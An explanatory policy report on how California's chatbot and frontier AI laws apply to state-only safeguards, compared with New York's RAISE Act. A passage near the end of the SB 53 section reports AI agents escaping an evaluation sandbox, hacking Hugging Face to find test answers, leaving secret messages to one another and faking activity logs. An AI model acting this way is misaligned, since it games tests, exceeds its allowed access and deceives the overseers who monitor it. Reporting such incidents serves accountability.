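# California-only AI safeguards: meeting one state's safety rules without changing the model everywhere

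## What a California-only configuration is

A California-only configuration is a set of safeguards, access limits and monitoring rules that an AI company applies only to users it judges to be in California. The underlying model stays the same for everyone. California has passed several AI safety laws since 2025, and a company covered by one of them has to decide how much of its product to change, and for whom.

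One rule in Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like, adaptive replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. From July 2027, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a company that lets children in California use such a chatbot must take reasonable measures to keep it from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child. The company could retrain its model not to flirt with anyone, but then an adult in Ohio who enjoys romantic role-play would lose it too. The company could instead leave the model unchanged and turn on different controls for minors in California, such as an instruction not to flirt and a filter to catch replies that flirt anyway. The adult in Ohio would then keep the role-play, but a fourteen-year-old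 there would get no new protection.

That contrast combines two decisions: what to change (the model or the things around it) and whose experience to change. A company can also leave the model alone and add controls for everybody, or for every minor in the world. OpenAI did something close to the latter in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into a separate, more protected version of ChatGPT if its system estimates that they are under 18 or they give an age between 13 and 17. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes a global rollout, so OpenAI sorts users by age, not by state. A California-only version would need a similar system that also checks users' location.

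### The model and the system around it

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. All users normally share the same weights, so a company that changes them affects the answers people get in both Fresno and Boston.

Users interact with a model through a larger system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI model from the AI system. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The deployment configuration is everything around the weights that shapes what a user gets. A company's servers can assemble it anew for each request, so two people who type the same sentence can get different treatment even though the weights are identical.

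Developers can set a model's behaviour at several layers, and training is the deepest. They first train the model on very large amounts of data and then refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Changes at this layer reach every user and sometimes affect unrelated behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about entirely different topics. Such side effects are one reason to hesitate before retraining a model to satisfy a single state's rule.

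The system prompt is the instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and that updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. So the same weights already run with different instructions depending on how a person reaches them.

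A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks those that break a written policy. A company can apply a stricter policy to one group of users than to another. Routing means choosing which model receives a request, for example sending a conversation about self-harm to a model with more cautious training. If a company retrained a second model and routed only Californian minors to it, those minors would use different weights from everyone else, but the main model would not change.

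Feature settings turn whole functions on, off or down. Adam's Law relies heavily on these settings. By default, it limits a child to one hour per chatbot session and two hours a day across all of the company's chatbots. These limits call for an ordinary timer outside the model rather than retraining.

Account rules determine who can use a product and on what terms. They include age checks, links between a child's account and a parent's, and limits on what unverified users can do. They also include geoblocking, which means refusing a product or feature to users the company judges to be in a given place. Geoblocking is the bluntest configuration, since a chatbot that nobody in California can open needs no further safeguards there.

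Finally, logging records what users and models do. It does not change the model's replies, but staff and monitoring software depend on it to find problems, and some legal duties depend on it too. Under Adam's Law, a company that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep, for at least three years, the records that indicate the harm or the risk of it.

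Most of this technology is already in commercial use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use and found that fifteen had a technical basis in production at a major provider. This shows that the parts exist, but not whether a finished safeguard would satisfy a regulator. The rating also applies only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium skill at getting around controls. A company trying to comply with a chatbot law meets the first condition, and a teenager who wants out of the teen version probably meets the second, though a determined hacker may not.

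### Why the question arises in California

California is the most populous American state, and few companies that sell consumer products can afford to leave it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that most major AI companies operate in the state, and argues that SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, therefore sets a national standard in practice.

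SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it required protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, a disclosure that replies are artificial, and break reminders for minors. A little over eight months later, Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with a much longer list. It was one of 13 child-safety bills he signed that day (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the statute to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions.

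When rules change this quickly, configuration is more practical than retraining, because a company can rewrite a system prompt or change a timer setting much faster than it can retrain and test a model.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with companion chatbot laws, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. The duties differ between states. Washington requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Connecticut forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, which is a harder test to meet with a filter that works most of the time. A company that builds a special configuration for California may soon have to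 maintain a dozen of them, or it may apply the strictest rules everywhere. Brookings expects something like the second outcome for SB 53 because it thinks companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states.

### Three questions that decide whether it works

A California-only configuration is fully effective only if the rule depends on the user's location, the company can determine that location, and the harm stays there.

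The two chatbot laws pass the test of where the rule attaches. LegiScan's *Bill Text* of SB 243 places the legal duties on the operator, defined as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform "to a user in the state", and Adam's Law defines the term in nearly the same way. Settings that reach every user in California can therefore meet many of the duties in both laws, but not all. Adam's Law also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and to submit to independent audits, which the company's staff must handle whatever settings the users have.

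SB 53, by contrast, places duties on frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Among other things, the larger of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They cannot meet that requirement by treating users in California differently.

Location is harder to establish than the statutes' wording suggests. A company usually infers it from indirect signs like a network address, a phone's location setting or a billing address, any of which can point to the wrong place. "In the state" seems to mean presence rather than residence, so a Nevada teenager on a school trip to Los Angeles would count, while a Californian on holiday in Reno would not. A company may break the law if it misses someone who is in California, and if it wrongly includes someone in Arizona, it restricts a person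 the law does not cover.

Where a safeguard is only for minors, the company has to identify both location and age correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company correctly locates 95 percent of its California users and correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors among its users. If the two kinds of error are independent, the safeguard reaches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, of the children it is meant for. Adam's Law lets an operator skip determining ages by applying the children's protections to all users. Age errors then no longer leave children unprotected, but adults face most of the same limits.

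A safeguard applied only to California accounts can protect a user who is the person in danger, such as a child whom a chatbot encourages to hide self-harm from adults. Other harms can reach Californians from accounts outside the state. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model states that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. If a company ran its strictest cyber safeguards only for accounts in California, an attacker in Nevada could still use the less protected version against a hospital in Sacramento. Californians would be hardly any safer, even if the company located every user correctly.

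### Compliance is not the same as less harm

Complying with a rule means doing what it requires, and reducing harm means that fewer people get hurt. A configuration can achieve either without the other, though lawmakers hope that compliance will reduce harm.

An operator could comply with these laws without protecting users much, partly because of how lawmakers write the duties. The romance rule in Adam's Law calls for "reasonable measures", which is a standard for the company's effort rather than its results. An operator could install a sensible classifier, publish its policy, pass its audit and still miss a dangerous conversation. Bengio, who chaired the 2025 update, writes in its foreword that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The same update reports that sophisticated attackers, given ten tries, got past safeguards about half the time. That figure comes from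 deliberate attacks on models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to how often a filter would fail to protect a lonely fifteen-year-old. A regulator would most want evidence of that failure rate, which a certificate of compliance does not provide.

A company that limits its safeguards to California has the same legal position under California law as if it had protected every child in the country, but it protects far fewer children. A fourteen-year-old in Ohio, for example, would not get the safeguards.

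A product can also make teenagers safer outside California and still fall short of the state's law. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before Adam's Law was signed, and made it available to teenagers far beyond California. *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026) describes the product's protections as part of the baseline experience, which users cannot turn off. If these protections work, they reduce harm outside California too. But from July 2027, Adam's Law will require a default cap of one hour a session and two hours a day, and the break reminders and parent-set quiet hours listed in the launch announcement don't meet that requirement.

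The two aims may sometimes conflict. Adam's Law requires operators to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for younger children, and allows it for those aged 16 and 17 only with added controls. The drafters say they worry that safety measures may degrade as a chatbot draws on earlier conversations. O'Leary argues nearly the opposite, that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise concerning patterns over time. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the feature and the post offers no data. The statute also narrows the disagreement by exempting information necessary for a child's safety. Reading the law can't settle who is right, but if a company turned memory off for younger teenagers in California, left it on elsewhere and published what happened to both groups, people could at least compare the results.

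## Duties that follow the developer wherever its users are

Of California's safety laws, SB 53 is the one that a California-only configuration does least to satisfy. The law, whose full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and deals with catastrophes that the most advanced models might cause. Its duties depend on which models a company has trained and what it does with them, so nearly all of those duties would stay the same if the company had no users in California.

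SB 53's duties follow the developer wherever its users are because of the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. To know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, officials need facts about the model, and those facts are the same in every state.

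### Who the law covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier model, and its developer is a frontier developer. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

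SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These companies have the heaviest duties, and only they face the law's civil penalties. A start-up with a very large model and $50 million in revenue must still report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

None of these definitions mentions where the developer has its offices, where it trained the model or where its users live. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may therefore apply outside the state. Whether the Constitution allows this is a separate dispute.

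The definition of "deploy" doesn't mention location either. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If a San Francisco company opened a new model to customers in Germany and blocked everyone in the United States, it would still have deployed the model.

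Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines in two parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures and the types of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both, so the category is far narrower than that list suggests. The victims can be anywhere, so a developer must also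 assess the danger to people outside California.

### What a developer has to do

The statute requires a large frontier developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, that addresses ten topics. They include the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies based on its assessments, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

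The developer must also comply with the framework. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already begun publishing similar documents voluntarily before SB 53. Under the law, a large developer can now face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework.

The company mostly decides what its disclosures contain. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standards for them, and Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* similarly describes the law as requiring large developers only to make a plan and commit to it.

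The second publishing duty requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

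Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
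- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page gives developers a confidential channel for both the summaries and the incident reports.

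Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Frontier developers may not prevent employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so.

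The Attorney General alone can seek the civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each.

| Duty | Who has it | Could a California-only configuration discharge it? | Why or why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Large frontier developers | No | The company must produce a document that covers its frontier models. |
| Comply with the framework | Large frontier developers | Only for a safeguard that the framework itself limits to California | The company's own commitments determine what it must do and where. |
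| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | No | Making the model available to a third party anywhere triggers the duty. |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No | The deadline runs from discovery, wherever the incident happened. |
| Send summaries on internal use | Large frontier developers | No | The risk comes from the company's own use of the model, with or without customers. |
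| Avoid misleading statements | All, with an added rule for large developers | No | The rule covers the company's statements, and a regional difference could make a general statement false. |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No | The protection belongs to employees. |

A deployment configuration can still support some of these duties, for example by providing good logs that help staff discover incidents. But a company that kept detailed logs only for California accounts would be more likely to miss an incident that began in Texas, and SB 53 would require it to report that incident too once it found out.

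### Promising more in one state

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but that framework could call for a strict biological-weapons classifier on conversations in California and a looser one everywhere else. The statute does not forbid this outright, because it requires developers to describe their safeguards but sets no minimum for them.

The company would struggle to write the rest of the document, though. The framework has to apply to its frontier models, so it would have to address the risk from users in Nevada too. It also has to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to deploy. It would be hard to explain why the company needs the strict classifier in Fresno but not in Reno, when a weapon built in either city could kill people in both. The company could hardly cite California law as the reason, since SB 53 requires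 no particular classifier. It is therefore legally free to make such a promise, but that freedom is of little practical use.

Once the company published the promise, it would have to keep it. If engineers switched off the strict classifier in California for a month, the Attorney General could seek penalties. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might have to decide whether that month was one breach or thousands.

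If a company's framework promised to protect "every user in California", each mistake about a user's location could breach it, so a promise to protect "users we judge to be in California" would be easier to keep. A company that ran the same classifier everywhere could keep either promise without knowing where its users are.

If a framework promises the strict classifier without mentioning location, then on an ordinary reading the promise covers every user of the model. A company that ran the classifier only in California would break that framework, even though no Californian had lost any protection, and its public claims of compliance could become misleading. It could amend the framework to allow the split, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days. SB 53 therefore gives a company that has made general promises a reason not to switch to state-by-state safeguards,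 or at least not to do so without disclosing it.

### When a California version needs its own report

A company that builds a special configuration for California might also have to publish a new transparency report if the configuration counts as a "substantially modified version" of its model. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but it requires each large developer's framework to explain how the company determines when a change is substantial enough to require disclosure.

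The statute defines a frontier model by its training, which suggests that adding a session timer, a system prompt or an outside filter for California probably would not count as modifying the model, because the trained weights stay the same. Retraining a second set of weights for Californians would be much more likely to count. Even then, the answer might depend on how much the model's abilities or risks had changed and on the test in the company's framework. The company could choose a narrow test, but it would have to publish it.

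Suppose a developer tested a model with strong cyber safeguards, published the results, and later removed those safeguards for everyone outside California. It might not owe a new report, because the weights would be the same. But it could violate the ban on misleading statements if it kept telling the public that the old results showed how it managed the risk. A reader of the original report would reasonably assume that the safeguards were still running for most users.

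A developer might be able to leave a regional limit out of its transparency report. The report has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, and a company could argue that a restriction in one state is not generally applicable. But a large developer also has to summarise the steps it took under its framework for that model, so a California safeguard promised in the framework ought to appear in that summary.

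### Leaving California, and leaving New York

A developer that blocked every user in California would still be subject to SB 53. It would still be a frontier developer because it trained its models, and it would still deploy them to third parties elsewhere, use them internally and employ people who might report dangers. A company based in San Francisco would lose its California customers without ending any of its duties under the law. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not clearly end them either, because the law's definitions don't mention headquarters, though the move might strengthen a constitutional challenge.

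Withdrawing from California could help a developer only if losing its revenue there meant it no longer counted as large. For example, a developer with $520 million in annual revenue, 15 percent of it from California, would drop to $442 million if it left the state and lost that income. The following year it would no longer count as large, so it would escape the duty to publish and follow a framework, along with the civil penalties. The leading developers have far too much revenue for this to work.

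New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York State, according to Morrison Foerster. As amended in 2026, it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same kind of framework. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

Some of its other terms are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Delaying that conclusion is therefore riskier than under SB 53, which allows 15 days from discovery. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the programme's costs. If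 it fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day on top of the costs it owes.

A company could in principle escape the RAISE Act by withdrawing from New York, but it would have to do more than block New York users, because that would deal only with deployment. If some of the model's engineers worked in Manhattan, the company would still be developing it partly in the state. If it ran the model in a data centre near Buffalo, or its New York staff used the model internally, it would probably be operating it there. A business customer in Texas might also build the model into an app for New Yorkers, in which case the company would have to control its customers' users as well as its own.

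Offering a safer version of a model only to New Yorkers still counts as deploying the model in New York, so the state's duties apply to the model. A company might avoid those duties by keeping one model out of the state while continuing to sell others there, since the territorial test applies to each model separately.

Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can reuse much of its paperwork in all three states, so it has even less reason to adopt separate safety practices for each.

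### How compliance has gone so far

Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, though it said it had long preferred a federal framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company's framework, published on December 19, 2025, covers how it evaluates and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it responds to incidents. A company has to assess these risks for the model as a whole. A developer's framework would be the first place to look for any safeguard it had confined to California.

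Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group believed OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards the framework required. The model had crossed the company's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, which the group said obliged OpenAI to add protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

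The dispute exposes a weakness that would also affect any regional promise, although it did not concern where users were. A company's duty to comply is only as precise as the text the company writes, and the company can usually explain afterwards what it meant. A promise of "appropriate safeguards for California users" would be nearly unenforceable.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking compliance. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI objected that it contained no systematic way to verify this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 creates channels for companies and employees to send information to the state, but gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company or audit its models. Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about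 the law's design, but also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with the models' usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to the California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in the software linking their test environment to the internet and used it to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

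A Cal OES official told legislators at an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident plainly didn't fit, since they require injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, deception, is more debatable. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The law exempts such deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it, and this one was designed to test hacking. The state would still have had to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently did not think it did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs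 the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The episode revived the argument over SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and he may be right. But a California-only configuration would have done little to satisfy SB 1047 either, because those duties concerned the model and its developer.

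OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted mandatory monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the reporter that such rules might both protect the public and shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find the costs harder to bear. The proposal would extend SB 53 further into work done before a model has users.

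The state responded under broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, and the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

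Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, far below SB 53's maximum. It is also seeking court orders to change how the company works, and any profits from the alleged violations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the hack.

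The case shows that complying with SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from other claims, and the statute's duties are explicitly in addition to those in existing law. More evidence about SB 53 is due from January 1, 2027, when Cal OES must start publishing an annual report with anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. From the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A low incident count in the first report would be hard to interpret, because the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's threshold for reporting.

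## Duties that follow the user in California

A company that successfully blocks everyone in California is free of the two chatbot laws, but not of SB 53. A company that keeps serving Californians can limit some of its compliance work to the state, but public documents, tests and outside audits are much harder to limit in this way.

### What SB 243 asks of operators

SB 243 covers operators of companion chatbot platforms. The statute's text on LegiScan excludes bots that only handle tasks like customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss topics outside the game, such as self-harm, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that classification may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether a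 customer's repeated interactions with a bot count as "sustained".

If a reasonable person would mistake a chatbot for a human, its operator must show a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial. A bot called Emma that describes her weekend plans would need the notice, while a cartoon robot that introduces itself as software might not. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that advocates thought this test was vague and would invite disputes. An operator can easily avoid such disputes by showing the notice to everyone.

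The suicide and self-harm rule has the strictest wording. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. In practice, the operator needs a classifier that reads users' messages, a separate check on the chatbot's replies, and a prepared referral. The rule protects adults as well as children, so the operator doesn't need to know anyone's age to follow it.

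Operators must also warn users, wherever they open the platform, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

From July 1, 2027, each operator must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal ideation. It can't include personal information about users, and the office will post data from it online. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a company could report few either because its classifier misses most users in danger or because few of its users are in danger.

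An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, required regular third-party audits and a public summary of the findings. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support after this and other changes.

SB 243 relies on injured people to enforce it. Anyone who suffers an injury in fact because of a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advised operators to comply promptly because of this liability. If a company with a California-only configuration wrongly places even one California user in Nevada,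 that user could sue over any injury caused by the missing protocol.

SB 243 imposes three further duties only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Axios noted that this approach is weak because companies can easily claim not to know who is a minor.

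### What Adam's Law changes

Adam's Law, by State Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, removes that excuse. It requires an operator that doesn't determine users' ages to give everyone most of the children's protections. An adult in Fresno would then start with a one-hour session limit. Under the text published by GovBuddy, the operator could not lift the limit until it had actual knowledge that she was an adult.

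An operator can also determine users' ages and then shut children out. Eichen and Leong point out that such an operator would only have to meet the age requirement and publish a description of how it does so. It would not need a risk assessment, parental controls or an audit. A company could do this in California alone and keep serving teenagers in other states, which makes exclusion the least demanding California-only way to comply with the law. Exclusion also leaves Californian teenagers without the product, including any who used it safely.

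Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the new protections for children don't start until July 1. For those six months, neither chatbot law will require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit material. SB 243's general AI notice, suicide protocol and warning about minors will remain. The age requirement also starts in January, but an operator that chooses to protect everyone as a child may have few protections to apply until July. A separate bill, SB 300, would have tightened SB 243's rule on sexual content, but it won't fill the gap because the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). A company can leave its existing protections on during the gap, and it would be hard to explain to parents why it hadn't.

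From July 2027, an operator that allows children must also take measures that reasonably mitigate the dangers to children it finds in its risk assessment. It must turn off push notifications by default, in addition to the default limits on time and memory. Only a parent can change these defaults, so a child without a linked parent account keeps them. The operator must let parents adjust each one and block access entirely for a child under 16.

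Under one of the law's two enforcement routes, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a faulty location check left 2,000 children in California without the default time limits, and a court found one negligent violation, the penalty could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue, but only over the duties concerning the crisis protocol, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices and measures against harmful replies. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue over a missing risk assessment or a late audit. The duties they can sue over are therefore almost exactly the ones a company can meet with a California-only configuration.

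### Sorting the duties by what it takes to meet them

Together, the two laws contain dozens of requirements, which call for five kinds of work.

| What the operator needs | Examples | Can it be confined to California? |
|---|---|---|
| A notice | AI disclosure, crisis referral, usage reminders | Yes |
| A setting | Memory, push notifications, time limits, parental controls, advertising | Yes, though children who cross the state line cause trouble |
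| A filter on outputs | Suicide content, romance, flattery, claims to be human | Largely, if controls outside the weights work well enough |
| A document | Published crisis protocol, child safety policy, annual report | The subject can be, but the readers can't |
| An assessment of the whole product | Risk assessment, tests of the interface, audit | Only in part |

Notices are the easiest duty to confine to California, because the company's app can show an extra message to users there without involving the model. For children, though, Adam's Law requires the operator to repeat the AI notice during long conversations and use language that suits a child.

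Settings are nearly as simple until a child travels. A thirteen-year-old might live with her father in Reno and spend weekends with her mother in Sacramento. The law limits total time per day but doesn't specify whether minutes spent in another state count. If she chats for 90 minutes in Reno on Saturday morning and arrives in Sacramento that afternoon, she may have two hours left or only thirty minutes. Memory raises a similar problem. The statute defines it as the use of prior conversations in future ones, so a chatbot that drew on Thursday's Reno conversation while she was in Sacramento would probably violate the default setting. The company would have to block access to her earlier conversations when she entered California, then decide whether to restore it on Sunday night.

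The rules on advertising and data complicate matters even after a child's visit to California ends. An operator may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot, or use what she says in a chat to target ads at her. It may show ads based on cruder information, such as her age, her device or an imprecise location. To keep these rules inside California, the company would need to tag each piece of data with the place of collection and keep the tag attached after the girl went home, so applying the rules to all children would be simpler.

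Filters are more difficult. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing fourteen things to a child. Some are easy to describe to a classifier, such as claiming to be human or urging the child to hide her use of the app from her parents. The ban on excessive flattery is harder to apply because it covers praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a system has to assess whether the praise fits what the child did. A classifier that reads one reply at a time may also miss flattery that builds up through repeated compliments over an evening.

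The chatbot also may not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. This comes close to forbidding what makes it a companion chatbot, since the legal definition depends on the ability to meet a user's social needs. If training has made the model warm and prone to encourage dependence, a filter can remove the worst sentences but leave the child's relationship with the chatbot mostly unchanged. The company might then need different instructions or weights for these children.

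The law expressly allows chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. If a company blocked every mention of these subjects in California, it would lower its risk of giving a forbidden reply, but a child looking for help with a violent parent would get nothing useful.

### Documents and audits don't stay local

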